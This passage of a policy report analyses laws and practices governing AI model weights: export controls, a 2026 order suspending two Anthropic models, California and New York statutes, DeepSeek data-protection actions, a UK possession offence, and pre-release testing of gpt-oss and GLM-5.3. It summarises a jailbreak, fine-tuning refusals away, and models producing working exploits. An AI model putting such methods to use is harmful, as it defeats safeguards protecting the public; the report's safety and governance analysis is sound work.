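### The 2025 export rule on model weights

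Four months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a rule on advanced chips and AI models. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The Bureau would normally refuse the licence unless the destination was one of 18 partner countries, such as Japan or Germany. Companies based in those countries or the United States often did not need a licence if they met certain security conditions.

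The Bureau was mainly concerned that a single leak of the weights would be permanent, so the rule did not restrict foreign customers' use of a hosted model over the internet.

It also excluded published weights, partly because the export regulations do not cover "published" software and technology, according to the National Law Review. The Bureau also gave practical reasons. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open-weight models less powerful than the best closed ones. It thought that, for now, the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. For example, open weights let small research groups study safety, and small companies had used open-weight models to build leading translation tools.

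The exclusion meant that the rule controlled a small disclosure much more strictly than a large one. An American developer that had trained a model above the threshold would have needed a licence to send the weights to one Brazilian company, and the Bureau would probably have refused it. The developer could have put the same weights on a public website, where that company and everyone else could download them, without a licence. The rule probably encouraged very little publication, though, because few developers would give away a model that cost over $100 million just to avoid an export licence.

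Publishing one model could also free others from control, because the rule exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence. The Bureau reasoned that nobody would steal a weaker model when a stronger one was free. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar exemption from security duties, but the American rule compared models by training operations.

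The rule also exempted some derivatives of published models. Someone could train a published model further and keep the result private, as long as the extra training stayed within 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. In the example above, a quarter would be 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but GAO, the audit office of Congress, gives 15 May as the main compliance date. Shortly before that date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Hamamoto (2026) reports that the government formally rescinded it 18 months later, on 19 November 2026, and removed the entry for model weights from the control list.

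### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

While that entry was still on the list, the government used export controls on hosted models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Fable 5 had launched three days earlier. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

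The US order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes. But the company disabled both models for everyone because, according to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Stan describes this as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

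Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls the order an export control directive that cited "national security authorities", but names no particular law. The 2025 rule would have been a poor legal basis for the order, because the rule did not restrict remote access and exempted people employed by American companies from its licence requirement for foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

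Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. As Anthropic described it, the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It complied with the order but argued that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models.

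Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, and the government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter, so it is hard to judge whether the order was justified. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access.

Anthropic could turn the models back on from its own systems, much as OpenAI returned users to an older version of GPT-4o in 2025. The government could therefore act on uncertain evidence and reverse its decision later, although customers had to do without the models in the meantime.

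### If Fable 5's weights had been public

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights at launch on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them by the evening of 12 June. For comparison, users re-uploaded WizardLM-2 within hours. Anthropic could still have deleted its official page, stopped serving the model and cut off its foreign employees' access to its own copy, but it could not have removed a copy from a computer in Berlin or even known that the copy existed.

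The government might also have lacked the power to issue the order. If the export regulations do not cover published technology, a directive based on them would have had little force once the weights were public. Officials would then have needed another law to act against the websites and hosting companies that distributed the model, and would have had to approach each one separately.

If the model had been open-weight, the jailbreak would have mattered much less, because anyone with the weights could have fine-tuned the refusals away. Anthropic tried to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, monitor use, and shut down attacks it detected. It had begun keeping customer data for 30 days to help with this. It could not have monitored copies running on other people's computers.

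The government would have had to object before 9 June, and it had a chance to. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of dangerous requests. If officials learned of the disputed method only after launch, a review before release would not have caught it either.

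A hospital or software company running its own copy would have kept working on 13 June, whether or not the government's concern was sound.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require after publication

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts, co-led by Li, to recommend a different approach. Wiener then introduced SB 53, which his office described as turning companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law has no shutdown requirement, and it does not forbid developers from releasing models they consider dangerous.

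SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, because the law's definition includes making the model available for others to copy or modify. The developer must publish a report on the model before or at release. Developers above that revenue threshold must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks in the report, and must publish a general safety framework, follow it and review it every year.

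After publication, the most important continuing duty is to report critical safety incidents. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that learned someone had used a downloaded copy to cause a catastrophe would probably have to report it. But the law does not require the developer to trace copies, warn the people who have them, or withdraw the model. The security practices in the developer's framework need only protect unreleased weights.

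New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done. Amendments agreed with the governor removed this ban.

| Measure | What it restricted | Published copies held by others |
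|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, shutdown duty (vetoed) | Models and derivatives the developer controlled | Outside the duty |
| SB 1047, rule on release (vetoed) | The decision to make a model available | Considered before release |
| Export rule of 2025 (never enforced) | Exports of unpublished weights | Excluded |
| Directive of June 2026 | Foreigners' access to two hosted models | None existed |
| SB 53 (in force) | No model directly; requires reports and a safety framework | Serious incidents probably reportable |

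### A sensible limit or a gap

There is a good case for limiting shutdown duties to copies the developer controls. A developer could comply with a wider duty only by never publishing its weights, so the duty would effectively ban open weights. If legislators want a ban, they should propose one openly and weigh it against the benefits that the Bureau of Industry and Security listed. The California Chamber of Commerce also argued, reasonably, that responsibility should rest mainly with the person who misuses a model, since the original developer may be unable to foresee or prevent the misuse.

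But a developer that publishes weights chooses to give up control, knowing the choice is permanent. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, one hosted and one with public weights, and officials later find the same dangerous flaw in both. The company with the hosted model faces the harsher order, even though its fault can be corrected. Officials can have its model switched off that evening, and it loses the income. The other company can delete its download page and report any incidents, but its model stays in use.

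This difference probably leads few companies to publish their weights. A developer that publishes its weights also lets competitors sell access to the model, which is a large sacrifice to avoid a shutdown order that may never come. The effect on customers could be larger. After June 2026, a business outside the United States had a new reason to prefer a model that the US government could not shut off.

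Wiener argued that SB 1047 encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening open models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). His argument is stronger than critics of the kill switch acknowledged. Although the bill did not require developers to control other people's copies, it required them to assess the risk of those copies before release and prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. That rule would have made the gap left by the limited shutdown duty much smaller.

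SB 53 keeps the limit but has no such prohibition. A developer could publish a report that acknowledged a serious risk and release the weights anyway, provided it followed its own framework. The law allows the report and the weights to appear at the same time, so an outside expert might have no chance to point out a mistake in the risk assessment before people started downloading the model.

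## Laws that act on hosts, users and holders of copies

The US government was able to have Fable 5 switched off because Anthropic was under its jurisdiction and controlled every copy. When a provider is abroad and uncooperative, or has published its weights and controls only its own copy, authorities can act against the companies that distribute the product, the organisations that use it, or the people who have it on their computers. Data protection authorities in Italy, South Korea and Germany acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, and the German authority acted through the app stores. In 2026 the United Kingdom passed a law making it a crime to possess an AI tool made for generating child sexual abuse images.

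### The 2025 measures against DeepSeek

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and also runs a chatbot on its own servers, which people use through an app or website. The authorities objected to the chatbot, mainly because of how DeepSeek handled users' data.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, was the first to act, sending DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and was not subject to EU data protection law. The Garante rejected this response in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) because people in Italy could still reach the website and registered users could still log in. It ordered an immediate and "definitive" limitation on processing the data of people in Italy through the DeepSeek service. Among other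 breaches, DeepSeek had stored the data in China without the required safeguards and had failed to appoint a representative in the EU.

In South Korea, new downloads of DeepSeek's app stopped on 15 February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*. People who already had the app or used the website could continue using them. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission advised them not to enter personal information while it investigated.

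The Commission published its findings in April. According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), the Commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the user prompts it had transferred to a company called Volcano and appoint a representative in South Korea. If DeepSeek accepted within ten days, the recommendations would have the force of a correction order. DeepSeek accepted some of them, published a Korean privacy policy and restored downloads after about two months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

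Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek on 6 May to remove its apps from German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for those transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. The Edge Singapore (2025) reported that Kamp could have fined the company but decided not to because she could not have collected the money in China. Instead, she notified Apple and Google on 27 June that the app was illegal content (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

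Kamp used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It lets people report illegal content to a platform, which must review the report and decide what to do, so a report is much weaker than an order. Both companies refused to block the app, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's *Jahresbericht 2025*. At the end of 2025, Kamp's office planned to challenge the refusals through the companies' complaints procedures. If that failed, it could start a dispute settlement procedure.

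Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* asks whether app stores should judge complex data protection disputes. The question is fair, because Apple and Google could not have agreed with Kamp without deciding whether Chinese authorities' access to company data made DeepSeek's safeguards inadequate, which is difficult even for a specialist regulator. They also had no court ruling to rely on. But Kamp had few other options against a company with no office in the EU.

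By the start of 2026, South Korea had closed its case, Germany's was unresolved, and Italy's order had no end date. DeepSeek changed its practices only in South Korea, probably in part because it wanted new users there.

None of these measures targeted the downloadable weights. The Italian order covers processing "in the context of the DeepSeek service", and the German notices concerned an app. The day after the order, a person in Rome could still run DeepSeek's R1 model on their own computer, and businesses elsewhere could keep hosting it.

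This is not a failure of enforcement, because a copy of R1 on a computer in Rome need not send anything to China. Someone worried about those transfers can avoid them by downloading the weights and running the model locally. The weights would matter more if the complaint were about the data DeepSeek used to train the model, since every copy would then have the same fault.

### Models trained on unlawfully processed data

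Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, what happens to a model if its developer broke data protection law while training it. The Board addressed the question in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024.

The answer depends first on whether the model still contains personal data. People can sometimes get a language model to reproduce a name, an address or a whole passage from its training texts, even though it does not store those texts as a list. The Board would treat a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. This is harder to show for published weights than for a model that only a company's own staff can use, because an unknown number of people can try any extraction method on published weights.

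If the model is anonymous, data protection law does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training does not make later use unlawful. The law still covers any new personal data a user feeds into the model. If the model contains personal data, the consequences depend on who uses it. When the developer uses its own model, an authority has to consider case by case how far the original breach affects that use.

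The Board expects an organisation that deploys another developer's model to assess whether the developer trained it unlawfully. The organisation should consider where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. How thorough the assessment must be depends on the risk to the people whose data is in the model. A provider's declaration under the AI Act that a high-risk system complies with data protection law may help, but it is not conclusive.

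Suppose a hospital in Spain downloads an open-weight model to summarise patients' letters. Two years later, a court finds that the developer trained the model on medical records stolen from an insurer, and researchers show that the model can reproduce some of those records. The hospital may have done nothing wrong at the start if it made reasonable checks. But after the ruling it can no longer claim ignorance, and if it keeps using the model, an authority could limit or ban that use under the same power that Italy used against DeepSeek.

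The Board also says that an authority can fine the developer, temporarily limit its processing, or order it to erase the data it processed unlawfully. If that is not possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole training dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. A developer that can fix the problem by retraining the model therefore has a good argument against an order to erase it without a replacement.

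If the model is open-weight, such an order removes only the developer's own copy. An authority would have to find every other organisation that holds a copy and deal with each one separately. Data protection law also exempts purely personal or household activities, so someone who runs the model at home for personal use generally has no duty to check how the developer trained it, even if a hospital has had to stop using the same model.

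The opinion guides national authorities but does not bind the courts. The European Commission proposed changes to the underlying data protection law at the end of 2025, according to the Berlin commissioner's annual report. Any change to the law would take precedence over the Board's reading of the old text.

### The UK offence of possessing an image generator

UK law already banned making, possessing or sharing child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, but the models that offenders had adapted to produce them were legal. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, published in May 2026, gives this gap as the reason for a new offence.

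Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates the offence for England and Wales, and the next two sections create near-identical ones for Northern Ireland and Scotland. It is an offence to make or adapt a thing to create such images or make them easier to create, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. "Thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which would cover a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

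The prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant produced an image or made the tool. Someone accused of possession has a defence if they can prove that another person sent them the tool unasked and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. They also have a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the tool was.

Both individuals and companies can commit the offence, and a director who consented to a company's offence is also guilty. British nationals and companies can also commit it abroad. The operator of a website that stores users' files is not guilty if they did not know what a file was when it was uploaded, and promptly remove it or block access once they know. The operator of a model hub therefore does not have to inspect every upload, but has a strong reason to act on a credible report. Under section 77, someone who runs a website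 intending to facilitate child sexual abuse faces up to ten years in prison.

According to the factsheet, the offence will not criminalise AI developers whose models other people misuse. This follows from the words "made or adapted". Stable Diffusion 1.5, for instance, can produce pictures of almost anything, so an unmodified copy would probably fall outside the offence, even though its training data included links to abuse images. The offence would cover a derivative fine-tuned to produce abuse images, even one with an innocent name.

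A law this strict could make it risky to test a model's safeguards. A UK Parliament memorandum on the bill explains that developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or check that improvements worked. The original bill let ministers authorise tests, but only for investigating these image generators. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) announced an amendment that extended the power to testing for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Ministers can now make regulations that give authorised testers a defence, but a well-intentioned researcher without authorisation under those regulations could still be breaking the law.

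The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but the offence did not take effect then. Under section 255, a Secretary of State chooses the starting date for England and Wales, while Northern Ireland's Department of Justice and the Scottish Ministers choose their own. Only certain parts of the Act came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The official online text still marked all three versions of the offence as "prospective" in late August. Prosecutors cannot charge anyone with the new offence until it takes effect, though they can already bring cases over the images themselves.

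From that date, the offence will also cover copies people already have. Suppose someone downloaded one of these tools in 2024, when the tool itself was legal, and has not opened it since. If they knowingly keep the file after the offence takes effect, they will be committing a crime, because the law applies to possession, which continues for as long as they have the file. This is true even if they never dealt with the developer, accepted a licence or supplied anything to anyone. A certificate's expiry would not affect them, because they never needed a certificate.

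### Who each measure binds and what escapes it

| | Measures against DeepSeek | Opinion 28/2024, as applied to deployers | UK offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | DeepSeek; in Germany, app stores must also review a notice | Organisations that use a model containing personal data | Anyone who makes, possesses or supplies the tool |
| What needs proof | DeepSeek handled users' data unlawfully | The deployer must be able to show that its own use is lawful | Someone made or adapted the tool for creating abuse images |
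| What escapes | Downloaded weights | Anonymous models and private use at home | General-purpose models, and copies that police never find |

Who bears the burden of proof makes a large practical difference. A data protection authority can ask a hospital why it is allowed to use a model, and a hospital that cannot explain risks enforcement action. Under the UK offence, the prosecution has to prove what the tool is for, but a defendant who claims ignorance has to prove it.

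The tool is even harder to find. The new Act lets border officers require a traveller to unlock a phone or laptop if they reasonably suspect that it contains child sexual abuse material. A scan of about 15 seconds then compares the files with a police database of known images. According to the factsheet, the scan looks only for material in that database. So it would not normally detect an adapted model on a laptop with no known images. If the traveller refuses to unlock the device, officers can seize it for a full forensic examination, which is more likely to find the model.

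In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70% produced useful intelligence. The sample is small and officers presumably did not pick travellers at random, so the result is weak evidence of how often the same scan would find anything on ordinary travellers' devices, which officers may not scan by force without reasonable suspicion.

The offence will therefore miss many people who keep quiet about what they have, but it can still do a lot of good. Police can charge someone when they find a tool but no images, sellers risk prison, and hubs have a clear reason to delete the tools.

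### Attaching similar duties to a lapsed certificate

A legislature could try to give certificates for general-purpose models some of the same force. Hosts would be the easiest to bind. A law could require hubs and hosting companies to check a public register and stop supplying any model whose certificate had lapsed. This would spare them the problem Apple and Google faced, because they would only have to look up a model's status, not judge the legal dispute behind it.

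Identical copies would be easy to find, since a hub can compare a file's checksum with the one in the register. But even a tiny change to the weights produces a different checksum, and many derivatives have no reliable record of which model they came from. The rule would also remove harmless models. A certificate may lapse because the developer went bankrupt or did not want to pay for another assessment, and users would then lose a working model that nobody had found to be dangerous.

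That problem goes away if the duty depends on a finding of serious fault instead of a date. If an assessment body withdrew a certificate because a model's safeguards had failed, it would have to publish its reasons, and hosts would then have to stop offering that version. As with any removal from hubs, this would mainly deter casual users.

Professional users could have a similar duty. The law could require a bank or hospital to check the register before using a model and regularly afterwards. If the certificate had merely expired, the organisation could keep using the model after considering the risk, as US agencies can with historical cryptographic modules. If the assessor had withdrawn the certificate over a serious fault, the organisation would have to replace the model or show that the fault did not affect its work. Inspectors could enforce this from its records. The main difficulty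 is that a small firm may not know which model is inside the software it buys, so its supplier would have to tell it.

Making it a crime to possess a model with an expired certificate would be far harder to justify. The UK offence is workable largely because tools adapted for creating abuse images have no lawful use outside authorised testing and law enforcement. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, from translating letters to repeating old experiments. Those uses would remain lawful after the certificate expired, and neither the file nor its owner's behaviour would have changed.

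A fair law would need a defence for people who did not know that the certificate had lapsed. Otherwise it would criminalise people who had forgotten about a file on an old laptop. Most private users would have that defence, because few of them would check the register.

Police would also have little basis for a search, because owning a computer and being interested in AI are not grounds for reasonable suspicion. Suppose 100,000 people have a copy of an expired model and 100 of them use it for serious crime. If police searched 1,000 of the owners at random, they would find about one criminal and go through the private files of about 999 others, so they would do better to look for evidence of the crimes.

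Supporters of a possession ban could point to governments that have banned legally bought guns and set a deadline for handing them in. But someone who deletes a model in front of a police officer may have another copy on a memory stick, whereas an owner who hands in a rifle no longer has it. The people most likely to comply with a ban would also be the least likely to misuse the model.

Banning possession of a particular general-purpose model could still be justified, for example if it gave a person with little training substantial help in making a biological weapon. The ban would miss many copies, but it would let police act before an attack, and even a small reduction in that risk might justify the burden on legitimate users. The ban would be based on evidence of what the model can do, so it should apply even if the model's certificate had three years left.

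## Assessing a model before its weights are released: gpt-oss and GLM-5.3

Hubs, employers and police can each stop some people from using a published model, but none of them can stop everyone. Before publication, the developer can stop everyone by keeping the weights private, because it holds the only copies. Assessors therefore need to identify a dangerous open-weight model before its weights go online. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with this in mind in 2025, and the Chinese developer Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 for extra tests in 2026. Both companies then published their models.

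### Why assessment has to come before release

Holding back a safe model for too long costs only the benefits lost in the meantime, but a developer that publishes a dangerous one cannot fully correct the mistake. A simple calculation shows how much this raises the value of early testing. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of containing a serious fault, a test has a probability *q* of finding it, and the fault would cause harm *H* if nobody acted. After release, the provider could still prevent a share *s* of that harm. The expected benefit of running the test before release is then

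*p* × *q* × *H* × (1 − *s*).

In an invented example, a model has a 2% chance of a fault that would cause $500 million in harm, and an early test has a 50% chance of finding it. If the provider of a hosted model could prevent 90% of the harm by switching the model off, the test is worth $500,000. If the developer of an open-weight model could prevent only 10%, the same test is worth $4.5 million. A check that is too expensive for a hosted model may therefore be well worth paying for before an open release.

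Even a refusal before release covers only one developer's model, and another developer may publish a similar one. Weights can also leak, as LLaMA's did.

An approval is less reliable than a refusal. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that irreversible release puts great pressure on pre-release checks. But Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A certificate issued before release would therefore mean only that competent people had looked for certain dangers and not found them.

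Someone other than the developer also needs the power to refuse a release. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office a report before release, but they still decide whether to release the model. For both gpt-oss and GLM-5.3, the company that wanted to publish the model also decided whether it was safe enough.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

An attacker can retrain an open-weight model, so how often the finished model refuses harmful requests is a poor guide to what the attacker could do with it. Developers had often measured safety that way, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how dangerous skilled attackers could make gpt-oss-120b, and whether its release would give attackers abilities they could not already get elsewhere.

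The OpenAI researchers played the attacker. They trained the model until it almost never refused, then trained separate versions to perform as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not publish these versions. The researchers assumed the attacker had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

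For comparison, the researchers used three open-weight models from China (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. They chose o3 because OpenAI had already judged it to be below "High" capability, a danger level OpenAI uses internally. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
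|---|---|---|
| Biology: obscure practical knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Biology: errors in published lab procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Biology: long questions about creating a threat | Lower | No clear difference |
| Biology: errors in unpublished lab procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Biology: average of four tests by SecureBio | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
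| Cybersecurity: professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Cybersecurity: attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports slightly different results for the release version. In these results, o3 also leads on the test of practical knowledge, and the gap on the professional hacking puzzles is three percentage points. None of the models matched the median expert's score of 42% at finding errors in published lab procedures.

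Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could fail that many times while searching a copy of a program for flaws, but probably not while trying to break into a company unnoticed.

The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. This seems a fair reading for biology. They did not retrain the Chinese models, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. But they also gave gpt-oss fairly basic tools and little training data, so a real attacker might get more out of it. For cybersecurity, they had no open-weight comparison, and the case for release depended on the model's low scores.

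OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: the research organisation METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist. They read a draft of the paper, saw unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked highly urgent. As a result, OpenAI added training data on fixing lab procedures and a new test whose questions were not available online.

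One of the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI rejected was to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best one. OpenAI replied that it had partly tried this and expected little further improvement. That expectation was plausible, because multiple attempts had added no more than four points in its cybersecurity tests.

The reviewers clearly improved the study, but they had no power to stop the release. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group judged the results.

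### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners would have access at first, in controlled environments.

The model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 83.8%. The page also gives scores for ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns flaws into working attacks. There GLM-5.3 was far behind, with 54.4 to Fable 5's 78.0.

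After the security partners tested the model, Z.AI opened it to more users on its own servers, and it published the weights on 28 August. *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use. An organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before it can offer the model to others as a service. That condition could influence a large cloud company, but it does not apply to a criminal who downloads the weights.

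This order of release meant that Z.AI could watch how people used the model while it was available only on servers that Z.AI or its partners controlled, and could cancel the publication if something went wrong. OpenAI's laboratory study of gpt-oss could not provide evidence of how people would use the model. But two weeks is a short time to learn how attackers would use a new model, particularly when the first users are chosen partners who mostly want to defend their systems.

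Z.AI also set the length of the delay in advance. It could have extended the delay, but a company that has promised a date faces pressure to keep it. It would be better to release the weights only after a result specified in advance, such as the partners failing to complete certain attacks with a modified version. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities.

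Like OpenAI, Z.AI acknowledged in advance that it would lose control of the model once the weights were public. The Hugging Face page has since shown 410,074 downloads in one month and 37 compressed versions.

The safety non-profit SaferAI tested the previous model, GLM-5.2, after its weights were public and found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The result came too late to keep GLM-5.2 private, but businesses could use it when choosing a model, and Z.AI could use it when training the next one.

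### Stricter thresholds for open weights

In November 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI published a general method for deciding whether to release weights. Tse and colleagues argue that assessors should set a lower threshold for treating an ability as dangerous in an open-weight model than in a hosted one. An open-weight developer can't control users the way a hosted provider can, and should assume that someone will remove the model's safeguards and share the modified version with people who lack the skill to remove them.

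Tse and colleagues' threshold depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-equipped attacker could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of it is tolerable. They give no formula for combining these factors and call for an overall judgment, so two careful assessors could reach different answers about the same model.

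Because the assessment includes society's defences, a refusal to release a model can be temporary. For example, an assessor might refuse a model's release in January because it can break into widely used hospital software, then approve the same weights in December, after hospitals have installed a fix. A temporary refusal is less of a burden than critics of release controls may assume.

The assessment places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with protective measures, such as limiting access to approved researchers or releasing the model gradually. In the red zone, the model has passed a threshold set for a particular danger, such as biological weapons, and the developer suspends or postpones the release.

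The yellow zone is difficult to apply to open weights. Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of a gradual release, but the last stage was a public download, which ended the protection the earlier stages had given. By then, the model should have met the standard for the green zone. If it had not, the gradual release would only have postponed an unacceptable risk by two weeks.

If an assessor moves a published model into the red zone, Tse and colleagues call for "ecosystem-level responses" because the developer can no longer suspend the release. Elsewhere in the framework, they discuss measures such as identity checks and monitoring by hosting platforms, shared warnings about misuse, and tracing derivatives. These could reduce the harm, but they have the same gaps as the laws on hosts and users.

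Z.AI helped write the framework and appears in it as an example of good practice, so the favourable account of GLM-5.3 deserves some caution. But following the framework would mean holding back some weights, which is against Z.AI's immediate interest because its business relies on publishing them.

Tse and colleagues propose matching the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would need the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one that matches them would need standard tests, and one well below them would need only a simple evaluation. A university that publishes a small translation model would then not have to pay for a biological weapons study.

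Few developers test their open-weight models adequately. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing tests were meant for closed models and miss the risks specific to published weights. They propose four ways to make testing proportional to those risks, and review 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family satisfied all four proposals, and most satisfied none. A certification scheme would therefore have to introduce testing that few developers now do, and it would need enough qualified assessors to avoid long delays.

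### How long an assessment stays accurate

GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can improve an existing model. Z.AI built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, released in June, and attributes every improvement to further training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, which also tests whether a model can produce working attacks, it solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, up from 39. Z.AI says the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company expected.

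An assessor who tested GLM-5.2 in June would therefore have seen much less hacking ability than Z.AI got from the same base model two months later. Most outsiders lack Z.AI's data, expertise and computing power and could not have repeated this, but a well-funded group might have come close.

The gpt-oss study found almost no such improvement in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues attributed this to general weaknesses: the model managed its time badly, used tools poorly and abandoned promising ideas. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these skills, so extra practice on hacking puzzles helped little. But if someone later finds a better way to train an old model to persist with promising ideas and use tools, its hacking could improve too, even if the training was meant only to produce a better office assistant.

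People also find new uses for a model that has not changed. In October 2026, two months after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, the research group Epoch AI reported that the model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

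Other changes make an old model less of a concern. Firefox's developers could shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would reduce the danger from every copy of GLM-5.3 without anyone finding those copies. Newer models also reduce an old model's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already get elsewhere. This happened to gpt-oss even before its release. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the study, and OpenAI found that they were competitive in biology with its deliberately altered version of gpt-oss.

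An assessor can estimate how quickly this will happen from the gap between open-weight and closed models. The estimates differ by subject and method:

| Estimate | Published | How far open-weight models trail closed ones |
|---|---|---|
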